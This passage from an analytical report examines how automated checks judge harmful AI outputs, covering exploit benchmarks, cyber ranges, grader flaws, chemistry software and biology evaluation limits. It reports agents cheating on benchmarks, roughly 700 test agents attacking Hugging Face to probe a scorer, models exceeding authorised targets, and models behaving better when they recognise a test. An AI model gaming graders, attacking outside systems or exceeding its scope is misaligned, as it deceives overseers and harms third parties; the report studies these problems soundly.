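The audit also covered only 58 cases, so a judge with a true error rate of 5% would have about a one in twenty chance of getting them all right. For most models, Wang and colleagues reduced the risk of error by using both judges and sending disagreements to human reviewers. The judges agreed on 294 of 313 attempts (93.9%).

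Anthropic ran the experiments on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and only the Claude judge graded them. In the audit, that judge wrongly passed 2 of the 28 unintended exploits, or about 7%. If it made errors at the same rate on Mythos Preview's 226 flags, the true number of successes would be about 152 instead of 157. The audit had so few of these cases that the real error could easily be a few times larger, but Mythos Preview would probably still beat GPT-5.5.

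#### Defences and time limits

The standard defences make it harder for an attacker to predict where a program keeps things in memory, or limit what a compromised part of the program can reach. Switching them on cut Mythos Preview's successes from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. An execution check therefore has to specify the target's settings as well as its name, because a model may be able to exploit a flaw in one configuration but not in another.

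Some of the fall may be due to chance, because an agent that solved a task once might fail the second time even with the defences off. A repeat run without defences would have shown how often that happens. Wang and colleagues also repeated only the solved tasks, so 45 isn't a score for all 898 tasks with defences on. Still, the defences clearly made a large difference, and 45 working attacks on defended software is a lot.

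The figures also depend on how long the agents had to work. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 found nearly all of its exploits in the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still finding new ones well after two hours. Across all the models and the longer runs, agents exploited 239 of the intended flaws, compared with 157 for the best single model in two hours. A failure under a time limit is weak evidence that a model can't do something, especially when nobody knows whether the task is possible.

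All of these results come from models without their usual cyber safeguards, so they show what somebody could do with an unfiltered model or a way past the filters. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5 and used ordinary prompts, the model made no progress towards an exploit on any task. The filters stopped it before its first action in 88.2% of cases.

Newer models do much better on other tests. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* for FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard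 ones. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of those levels. Neither model solved any Elite challenges.

FrontierCyber has no planted flaws, which makes it closer to real attacks than a task that begins with a known weakness. The model scored higher on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which suggests that human judgments of difficulty poorly predict what an AI will find hard.

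### Attacking a whole network

Real intruders usually have to get through several systems before they reach anything valuable. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range it built, The Last Ones, is a chain of 32 steps with planted weaknesses. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the chain, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average. Testers can give partial credit because they planted the route and know every step in advance. But a planted route also guarantees that a way in exists, which a real attacker can't count on.

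The institute's next major test had no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, and the models had to obtain a secret credential belonging to the administrator of the research section. A program can check the credential much as it would check a flag, by comparing the value the model submits with the real one.

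GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI cautions that it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) takes its headline figure from the fastest single run, which lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

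Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence about this one network. If each run had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be *p*^12, which is below 5% when *p* is less than about 78%. So the model's true success rate on Zero Energy is probably higher than that. But repeating the same test doesn't show how the model would do on a different network. ExploitGym covers many more targets, 898 in total, but makes only one attempt at each.

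#### The conditions of the test

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released version. Constantin adds that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November.

The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for an intruder or responding to alerts. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have escaped notice, kept their access or done real damage. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would have given a competent security team plenty of time to react, but it is unknown whether the team would have noticed anything.

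The models also began with more access than AISI intended. A mistake in the network's setup let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they effectively started inside the company's network, though without login details. AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version. Until then, the result is better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one.

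Some other conditions made the test easier or unusual. Zorz reports that AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well in a simulated network, and that the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 points out that this gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search, so it isn't obvious whether the simplification made the test easier or harder.

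The models had no internet access, and AISI didn't try every way of improving their performance. It describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for this network, but the models might do worse against a defended one.

AISI says the result supports OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical". Under OpenAI's criteria, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI's evidence relates to the second criterion.

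The automatic check covers only part of that definition. A machine can verify that the model obtained the right credential, but people judge whether the strategy was novel and whether the network counted as hardened. AISI considers the strategy novel partly because the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. Both judgements seem reasonable, but they are less certain than a credential match.

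### What running malware can show

Testing malware starts much like testing an exploit. Testers run the program on an isolated machine and record which files and settings it changes and which connections it tries to make. This can expose mistakes that someone reading the code would miss. For example, a program meant to lock a victim's files might crash after the first one or leave an unlocked copy behind.

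A successful run shows that the program does what its author intended on that machine. For example, a test can confirm that ransomware, which is used to demand money for restoring a victim's files, does encrypt them. But attackers also need to get the program onto the victim's computers, usually more than one. Whether they can do so depends on those computers and how their owners have set them up. Testers can't observe this on an isolated machine, because isolation stops the program from reaching any others. A simulated network like Zero Energy could show whether the program spreads among the machines in that network, but not whether it would spread among those outside.

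Whether malware stays unnoticed depends on the victim's security products and staff, which change over time. A program that a product misses today may set off an alarm next week. Whether the attack achieves its goal also depends on how people respond. A company with good backups can restore its files and refuse to pay, even if the ransomware worked perfectly. So a successful test on an isolated machine shows that the malware is correct, but it establishes only the first part of its effect.

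A test can also produce a false fail, where a program appears harmless but would work elsewhere. The program might need a particular version of Windows, or instructions from a server it can't reach from the test machine.

#### Writing a test for damage

A machine can check for damage only after someone has defined it. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) does this for a milder problem, accidental damage by coding agents that are trying to help. The benchmark contains 150 ordinary requests, none of them for anything harmful. After the agent finishes, two fixed programs inspect the files and settings it has left, one to test whether it completed the task and the other to test whether it caused a particular kind of damage. The agent sees neither test in advance.

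In one example, a user asks an agent for a script that adds the contents of a second file to a first one and renumbers the lines. Running the script again must not add the same material twice. The agent merges the files correctly, then empties the second file so that there is nothing left to add. The task test passes, but the user has lost the contents of a file they never asked the agent to change.

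Chen and colleagues call this a "harmful success". Every completed task is either harmful or safe, so:

task accuracy = harmful success rate + safe success rate

They tested four agents, all stronger than the models that helped build the benchmark. On average, the agents completed 95.1% of the tasks. They completed 58.2% of all tasks while causing the specified damage and 37.0% without causing it (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest safe success rate, at 44.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest, at 26.7%. Opus 4.8 also completed the most tasks, at 98.7%, so a developer who looked only at task completion would have picked the agent that caused damage most often.

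Chen and colleagues had an AI model reword ordinary tasks until an agent completed them and caused damage, then kept the 150 of 1,046 candidates that LLM judges rated highest. Because every request in the benchmark had already led at least one agent to cause damage, the 58.2% doesn't estimate how often these agents cause damage in everyday work. The benchmark does show that agents can cause damage while appearing to succeed, and it can be used to compare agents.

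The tests also contain errors. Three human annotators reviewed a sample of 25 benchmark tasks, and a majority judged 21 (84%) valid. A valid task had a realistic request, damage the user wouldn't expect, and a test that detected the damage correctly. If the sample is typical, about 24 of the 150 tasks have some defect. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, which makes sense because people differ over what a user would expect.

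Using fixed tests therefore moves human judgement to an earlier stage without removing it. This is still an advantage, because anybody can inspect a fixed test, and it gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same files. An LLM judge's verdict can change when researchers change the model or the instructions. Mistakes in a fixed test are also easier to find and correct.

The VeriHarm tests check only the final state of the system, and each checks for a single kind of damage. An agent that made private files public for ten minutes and then restored the setting would pass. This may be tolerable for accidental damage, because the lasting changes are often the ones that matter most, but it would be a serious gap in a test of malware. A program can steal data without changing any files, so testers would also have to monitor what leaves the machine, as Oke and colleagues do in their web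 tests.

Records of real attacks provide some evidence that isolated tests can't. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, affecting organisations in several sectors. The attackers used no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack, but AI changed the speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks. A test of whether a single exploit or piece of malware works would probably have found nothing unusual in these attacks.

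## How do checks that run the output go wrong?

A check that runs an exploit can still give the wrong verdict. Somebody has to write the program that decides whether the attack worked, and mistakes in that program can produce both false passes and false fails.

### Checks that accept the wrong thing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up a checklist for tests of AI agents. It has two main conditions. Outcome validity means that the check passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. They assessed ten popular benchmarks and found seven with flaws in outcome validity and seven with flaws in task validity.

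They then used the checklist to correct CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications with publicly known flaws. One check searched a log for a trace of a particular kind of attack, but the trace could appear even if the attack had failed. This inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points, equivalent to 13 of the benchmark's 40 tasks. Another check recorded whether anything had contacted a certain server. The agent was supposed to make the web application contact the server, but could pass by contacting it directly. The researchers had become suspicious of this check because agents passed it every time, and fixing it lowered success rates by 10%.

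Both checks relied on a sign that usually accompanies a successful attack, which is weaker evidence than a captured flag.

### Checks that a model wrote

Writing a separate check for every flaw takes a lot of expert time, so some researchers have a model do it. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, built CVE-GENIE, which sets up a copy of the vulnerable software, writes an exploit and then writes a program to verify it. They reported success on 428 of 841 publicly known flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 each.

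One of their examples is a flaw that makes a program crash with a particular error. The model's first verifier looked for the error's name in the output, but a fake exploit could easily print that name. It also stopped after 20 seconds, so it could have failed a real exploit that took longer. A second model criticised this verifier, and the revised one checked that the software was a vulnerable version and that the error came from the right part of its code.

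CVE-GENIE also automatically ran each exploit through its verifier and required a pass. This check catches a verifier that wrongly fails the exploit, but not one that passes everything. To measure how much the reviewing models helped, Ullah and colleagues removed them and reran the system on 15 flaws it had consistently reproduced before. It correctly reproduced only eight. The paper also reports a 47% increase in false reproductions, which matches the other seven. If those seven were the false reproductions, nearly half of the apparent successes were false, although 15 cases are too few for a precise rate and the models date from 2025.

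Models sometimes cheated at an earlier stage by building a simplified imitation of the software when they couldn't install the original. An exploit that works on the imitation is no evidence that it would work on the original, however good the verifier is.

### Checks that an agent can manipulate

An agent may also find a way to influence the check itself. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a tool that uses an AI agent to search a benchmark for ways to score points without doing the work. They used it to find 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of the ten, BenchJack got nearly perfect scores without solving a single task.

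The ten benchmarks cover skills such as programming, browsing the web and using a desktop computer. None tests whether agents can write exploits, so the result is only indirect evidence about cyber benchmarks. It also measures how high an agent could score if it set out to cheat, and cheating probably contributes much less to most published scores. But agents do cheat without being told to. The BenchJack paper cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that two models from 2025 cheated in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

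After one round of repairs to the benchmarks, the cheating methods BenchJack had already found almost always failed, but it often found new ones. The share of tasks it could cheat on fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. These had better initial designs, with features such as strong separation between the agent and the grader. Up to three rounds of repairs brought the share below 10% on all four, and to zero on two, though a stronger agent might still find ways to cheat on those two. Benchmarks that run the agent and the grader in the same place probably need a new design.

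### Tasks that nobody can solve

Failed attempts tend to get less scrutiny than successes. In ExploitGym, for example, human reviewers audited only attempts that had captured a flag. But an agent can fail for many reasons that have little to do with its ability.

A task may have no solution, or may become unsolvable later. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that 13 of 46 web-browsing tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, had broken because the websites had changed since the test's release. This lowered one agent's measured performance by 28 percentage points. Sealed copies of the software, like those in ExploitGym, prevent this kind of breakage.

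But a sealed copy can still contain a flaw that nobody can exploit. Wang and colleagues, who built ExploitGym, acknowledge that some of its flaws may be unexploitable and that they don't have a working exploit for every task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026), none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). OpenAI's technical report adds that the models had made many different attempts.

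If all 198 tasks are impossible, Claude Mythos Preview's 157 successes amount to 22.4% of the solvable tasks, rather than 17.5% of the total. The number of impossible tasks could be lower, since some of the 198 may have been too hard for OpenAI's models. It could also be higher, because OpenAI's version of the grader accepted any correct flag without checking which flaw the agent had used. A task with an unexploitable flaw would therefore count as solved if an agent got the flag another way.

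The same figures suggest that most failures in the original study weren't due to impossible tasks. The agents in that study together exploited 239 of the intended flaws, whereas OpenAI's models had answered 700 tasks correctly at least once. The looser grader and repeated attempts probably explain part of the difference.

### Attempts that end too soon

ExploitGym's two-hour limit cut off GPT-5.5 on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. The benchmark counts these attempts as failures, though some might have succeeded with more time. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 13% of tasks, so its success rate without the limit could have been anywhere from 13% to 49%. It would probably have been well below 49%, because the tasks that take longest are likely to be the hardest.

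Some attempts end before there is an exploit to check. When Ullah and colleagues compared models at installing vulnerable software, the best one succeeded for only 32 of 60 flaws. A final score that counted the other 28 as failed exploits would partly measure skill at installing software.

A check can also give no credit to an attempt that nearly succeeds. ExploitGym gives a zero to an agent that falls short of running code, even if it gains the ability to read protected memory. That is reasonable for measuring what an agent can do alone, but Wang and colleagues point out that a skilled attacker could turn a partial exploit into a working one. For that attacker, the zero would be a false fail.

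### Models that refuse, give up or hold back

Safety training can lower a model's score even when testers have switched off the external filters, because the model may still refuse tasks. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. Excluding the refusals would raise GPT-5.4's success rate only from 6.0% to 6.3%.

Giving up early probably matters more. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after deciding that a flaw couldn't be exploited. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each task and had 7 successes, while the older Opus 4.6 spent 67 minutes and had 15. The models may sometimes have been right to stop, since some tasks may be impossible. But an attacker could tell a model to keep trying, so a low score from a model that gave up early is weak evidence that it couldn't do better.

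An execution check also can't distinguish a model that is holding back from one that lacks the ability, because it records only a failed attempt in both cases.

### When the scorer becomes the target

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents were involved. OpenAI called that figure accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

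METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's account gives more weight to attempts to look up solutions. The two accounts overlap, because OpenAI also found that many agents continued the attack when they already had a correct flag, since they expected the scorer to reject it. METR's investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, many of them extremely long, and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Their conclusion about motive is therefore less certain than the fact that the attack happened.

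The agents' expectation came from the benchmark's paper, which requires an exploit to use the intended flaw. METR believed that OpenAI hadn't implemented this check, and OpenAI's account confirms it. A correct flag would have passed even if the agent had cheated to get it, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve the agents' scores.

Because of the missing check, OpenAI's internal results on ExploitGym are comparable to the published counts of captured flags, not to the counts of successes.

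Impossible tasks seem to have contributed to the attack. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. An agent that can't pass honestly, and gets no credit for reporting that a task is broken, can improve its score only by cheating. OpenAI says it is expanding the use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks or stopping safely.

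The company also built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. But the news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

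### What to ask about a pass rate

Published results often leave out the information needed to judge them. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu, Jin and colleagues assessed, eight didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. A reader who comes across a pass rate should look for answers to these questions:

- **What would an agent that does nothing score?** In τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, some airline tasks are deliberately impossible, and the right response is to leave the booking unchanged. An agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.
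- **Did the testers try the check on known cases?** A working exploit should pass, but not on a patched version. If no working exploit exists, the task may be impossible.
- **Which version of the benchmark and grader did they use?** *CyberEvolver* (2026) notes that version 2.0 of CVE-Bench incorporated fixes based on the checklist. Yet OpenAI's February 2026 safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex gave a score of 90% on version 1.0. How much the old faults contributed to that score is unclear.
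- **Which tasks did they leave out?** The 90% covered only 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks. Counting the other six as failures would reduce it to 76.5%.
- **How did the failed attempts end?** Timeouts, refusals and early exits should have their own counts, because more time or a different prompt might turn some of them into successes.
- **Did anyone read the records?** Reading a sample of passes can expose cheating, and reading a sample of failures can expose broken tasks and models that stopped trying.

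## How much can chemistry software say about a harmful answer?

Harmful answers are harder to check automatically in chemistry than in computer security, where code can be run to see whether it works, but easier than in persuasion, which has no such test. Software can estimate some of a molecule's properties and suggest ways to make it, but confirming these predictions takes laboratory work.

### What the software takes in and gives out

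A property predictor takes a molecule's structure, given as a list of features or a graph of which atoms bond to which, and estimates properties such as melting point, solubility or toxicity. It learns how structure relates to these properties from molecules that chemists have already measured, sometimes millions of them.

Some properties are much easier to predict than others. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert-group report from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), says that software's estimates of how readily a liquid evaporates are almost as accurate as experimental measurements. Toxicity is harder to predict because it also depends on how the body absorbs a substance, what the body turns it into and which organs it reaches.

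Many predictors work on the principle that similar molecules behave alike. In a simple version, the estimate for a new molecule is an average of the test results for known ones, weighted by similarity:

estimate = (*s*₁*y*₁ + *s*₂*y*₂ + …) ÷ (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …)

Here *y* is a known molecule's test result (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic) and *s* is its similarity to the new molecule, from 0 to 1. Suppose two molecules are known, a toxic one with a similarity of 0.9 and a non-toxic one with a similarity of 0.3. The estimate is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. If the similarities were 0.09 and 0.03, the estimate would still be 0.75, even though the new molecule would barely resemble either of them.

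Real predictors are more complicated, but they have the same weakness. Most return a number for any structure, even one so unfamiliar that they should return "unknown" instead. In Barr and colleagues' terms, they should be partial oracles, which give no verdict on some inputs. Chemists call the range of molecules for which a predictor is trustworthy its applicability domain, and more carefully designed tools warn users when a molecule falls outside it.

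A predictor's error grows as molecules differ more from its training data, because it has learned nothing about features absent from that data. A program trained on ratings of a thousand brownies, all made with sugar, would still rate one made with citric acid instead. Predictions can also be wrong for molecules similar to those in the training data, since a small change in a molecule sometimes greatly changes its effect.

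Published accuracy figures mostly describe performance on known chemicals. The OPCW report cites a 2018 study by Luechtefeld and colleagues, whose model averaged 87% balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) across nine toxicity tests and 190,000 chemicals. Repeating the animal tests gave the same result only 81% of the time. The model's accuracy is impressive, but researchers can calculate accuracy only for chemicals that already have test results, so the figure is little guide to how the model would perform on newly invented molecules.

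A predictor that is 87% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when the property is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 molecules are highly toxic, and the predictor's sensitivity and specificity are both 87%. It would correctly flag 87 of the toxic molecules and wrongly flag 1,287 of the others, so only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

Agreement with animal tests also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for people. *A primer on why computational predictive toxicology is hard* cites the chemist Derek Lowe's view that no existing AI system had reduced the risk of a drug failing in clinical trials because of toxicity. Newer systems may do better. Lowe's view is compatible with the 87% figure, because a model can reproduce a standard test well and still fail to predict what happens in a patient.

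#### Planning a synthesis

A synthesis planner starts from the structure of a target molecule and works backwards. It looks for a reaction that could produce the target, then for reactions that could produce the ingredients, until it reaches materials that a laboratory can buy. It returns a sequence of steps, often with a predicted yield or a confidence score. The planner learns its rules from records of past reactions, and chemists publish far fewer failures than successes.

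The more steps a plan has, the more likely it is to contain an error. If a planner gets each step right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, a five-step plan has a 59% chance of being entirely correct (0.9⁵) and a ten-step plan has a 35% chance.

Even a plan with no wrong steps lacks the detail of a laboratory procedure. *Synthesis AI Part 5*, a researcher's blog post, describes a planner's output as a code for each substance, a label for each type of reaction and perhaps a confidence score. A contract laboratory can't work directly from that. The OPCW group likewise stresses the practical knowledge that chemists gain from troubleshooting and working at larger scales.

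Some software works out how to make a molecule while designing it. MIT's *A smarter way to develop new drugs* describes a model that proposes only molecules it can assemble from purchasable materials through permitted reactions. It finds a synthesis route in under a second, while separate programs can take minutes. MIT calls these molecules "guaranteed to be synthesizable", but the guarantee depends on the quality of the model's list of reactions, and a chemist might still find that a step fails.

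For harmless molecules, automated laboratories can close some of this gap. The OPCW report describes "self-driving" laboratories, where robots run an experiment and software uses the result to choose the next one. This gives chemistry something like an execution check, because instruments can show whether a reaction produced the intended substance, though not what the substance does to a person.

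Software can also help identify a substance, but only from a physical sample, which a chatbot's text answer doesn't provide. An instrument records the sample's spectrum, a pattern that depends on the substance's structure, and a program compares it with known or predicted patterns. The OPCW group recommends combining instruments that measure different properties, because two such instruments are unlikely to misidentify the same substance.

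#### Applying it to a chatbot's answer

If a chatbot gives a procedure for making a toxic chemical, a predictor could estimate how toxic the named product is, and a planner could indicate whether the sequence of reactions resembles known chemistry. These checks would catch some invented answers that an LLM judge would rate as convincing.

Neither program would assess the whole procedure, which might give a wrong quantity or leave out a step, as the glazed nuts recipe left out cooking times. The software also wouldn't show whether this particular person could obtain the materials, follow the steps and recognise a mistake. It can therefore help check parts of correctness, but it provides very little information about effect. It can also produce false fails, because a planner may reject a sound method that is missing from its records.

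### The 2022 drug-discovery experiment

The best-known claim about AI and chemical weapons comes from an experiment whose results were evaluated only by software. Hendrix (2022) recounts in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* that a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats invited researchers to a conference on the security risks of new technology. The researchers included a team from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina.

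The company had a program that generated possible drugs by proposing structures, scoring them with predictors and using the scores to guide its next proposals. The program normally penalised molecules with high predicted toxicity, but for the conference the team made it favour them.

Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that the program produced about 40,000 molecules with high predicted toxicity in under six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new structures that the predictor scored as more toxic than the known ones.

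The known weapons are evidence that the search led toward molecules that are actually harmful, since other people had already established their effects. They are weaker evidence about the new structures, for which the predictor had less relevant data. A search for high scores also tends to select molecules that the predictor overrates, so it was probably less accurate on the 40,000 than on ordinary molecules.

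The toxicity score didn't show whether anyone could make the new molecules, whether they would be stable in air or water, or whether they would act on the body as predicted. The team made and tested none of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods for designing cancer drugs, therefore concludes that the experiment showed how easily people can redirect such software, not that the structures were toxic. A predictor that guides a search towards harm can still be dangerous even if some of its predictions are wrong.

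#### Caveats and criticism

Urbina and colleagues worded their claims fairly carefully, writing of "virtual potential toxic molecules". They withheld the operational details and suggested restricting access to such models. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), they presented the work as a thought experiment that had turned into a computational proof. Ekins, in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, adds that the result alarmed the team too, and that the company had not licensed the program to anyone.

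Other accounts were less careful. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reported that the software was producing "deadly designs", although nobody had established that the designs were deadly.

Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agreed that reversing the software was easy and thought that anyone in the field already knew it. He objected to treating a list of structures as a threat. He argued that no model could reliably judge whether a molecule was feasible and affordable to make, and that many promising drugs fail because they are not, or because they have unexpected effects in people. A weapon would also need physical properties that the toxicity score did not measure. He expected virtually all of the 40,000 structures to be useless in practice, and saw little reason for anyone to want new agents when the old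 ones were lethal enough.

Jogalekar (2025) takes the opposite view in an opinion article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He writes that the software "found" more than 40,000 relatives of a known nerve agent, and that "assuredly more than a few" would be at least as toxic. He also argues that planning software weakens the old assumption that lack of materials, rather than lack of knowledge, holds people back. His overall conclusion is more modest. He thinks AI makes it "marginally but consequentially more probable" that people will make and use nerve agents.

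Both writers are guessing what fraction of the predictions are right, which nobody has measured. The list would contain about 40 highly toxic molecules if one in a thousand predictions were right, but probably none if only one in a hundred thousand were. Measuring the fraction would require making and testing the molecules, which no responsible laboratory would do for this purpose.

Von Csefalvay seems to have the better argument about what the 40,000 figure proves, but his practical objections are weaker now than in 2022 because planning software has improved. According to the OPCW report, AI tools can now help find routes and choose reaction conditions, which lowers the technical barriers to planning a synthesis. Planning is still only part of the work, and the report lists access to materials, specialised equipment and supply chains among the traditional obstacles.

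### How developers and public bodies judge chemical risk

AI developers rely mainly on experts and graded questions. They often report chemistry and biology together, so the evidence about each is hard to separate. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the spring 2025 safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a framework for reporting such evaluations. It also treats the two fields as a single category, "ChemBio".

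When a developer reports chemical and biological risks separately, chemistry gets much less space. Anthropic's November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5 covers chemical risks in less than a page, then spends about ten pages on the results of biological tests. Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 follows the same pattern. Such a short section gives outsiders little to check, though it doesn't prove that the company did little testing, since the company may have kept some results private.

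Anthropic's later verdicts cover chemistry and biology together. In its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons.

The company also asks whether its most capable models could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that this conclusion depended mostly on red-teaming, in which people probe a model for dangerous help. The testers, some of them experts, found the model lacking in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. The newest automated test MCNAIR knew of for this threshold involved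 designing RNA sequences, a biological task.

This kind of expert judgement covers more than a property predictor can, because experts can consider a whole plan and ask follow-up questions, but it is harder for outsiders to reproduce. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that at least twelve experts gave the model a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4. They considered it a time-saver that didn't consistently produce new insights. According to the summary, the model also had strong synthesis abilities but was weak at distinguishing workable approaches from unworkable ones, a skill that an LLM judge of chemical procedures would need.

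OpenAI also gives biology and chemistry a single rating. The technology site Notebookcheck reports that GPT-6 Astra received "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical". The site takes this to mean that the model can't yet create a novel virus or chemical threat entirely on its own. Readers can't tell from a joint rating whether the model came closer to "Critical" in chemistry or in biology.

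The OPCW also relied on experts. Its 15-person group, drawn from the organisation's scientific board, universities and industry, heard 26 presentations during 2025. The report calls the outside speakers' contributions "the primary foundation" for its recommendations, and much of the rest comes from published research. The report is therefore a good guide to what chemists thought the software could do in 2025, but it doesn't measure how much any particular chatbot would help someone.

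The group wants stronger evidence before the OPCW uses such software in its own inspections. It recommends validating the models against reference standards, with help from the laboratories that analyse samples for the OPCW. The OPCW has also run a research competition, which the group describes as a first step towards learning how far to trust computer-generated chemical data.

Predictions are needed most where measurements are scarce. In 2020 the treaty's members added four entries to its most restricted list, and the group says there is still little public information about the substances they cover. It suggests using AI to estimate these substances' properties, as an initial indication of whether existing protective measures are adequate. Outside scientists would have few published measurements to check those estimates against.

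## What can be checked by computer in biology?

No program can determine whether a written biological procedure would work. Software can check parts of one, such as a calculation or whether a robot could carry out the steps, but the outcome depends on living material that somebody has to grow and handle. Evaluators therefore score exam questions, computing tasks and simulated experiments. AI models now beat specialists on many of the exam questions, but it is much less clear what those scores mean for work in a real laboratory.

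### Why biology has no oracle

Biologists have only partial models of living things, and even good software can get a narrow question wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report from July, describes a test built around this weakness. Each task has five candidate proteins designed to bind to the same target. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, gave all five high confidence scores, but laboratory experiments had found that only one of them bound. GPT-5.6 Sol had the predicted structures, a computer and a browser. Even with four attempts per task, it identified the right protein in only 7.6% of tasks. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the test overstates how often such software is wrong, but binding is also far simpler than the behaviour of a whole organism.

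Results also depend on who does the work and with what materials, so a sound procedure can fail because someone mishandled a sample. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) notes that routine laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Even a physical test may not show whether a procedure works, because after one failure the experimenter often can't tell whether the instructions or the handling was at fault.

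The physical test is still the decisive one. *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (2025) describes such testing as requiring prohibitive amounts of expertise, time and equipment, even for ordinary science. Testing a dangerous organism would mean making it, which would often be illegal and could cause the harm that evaluators want to prevent.

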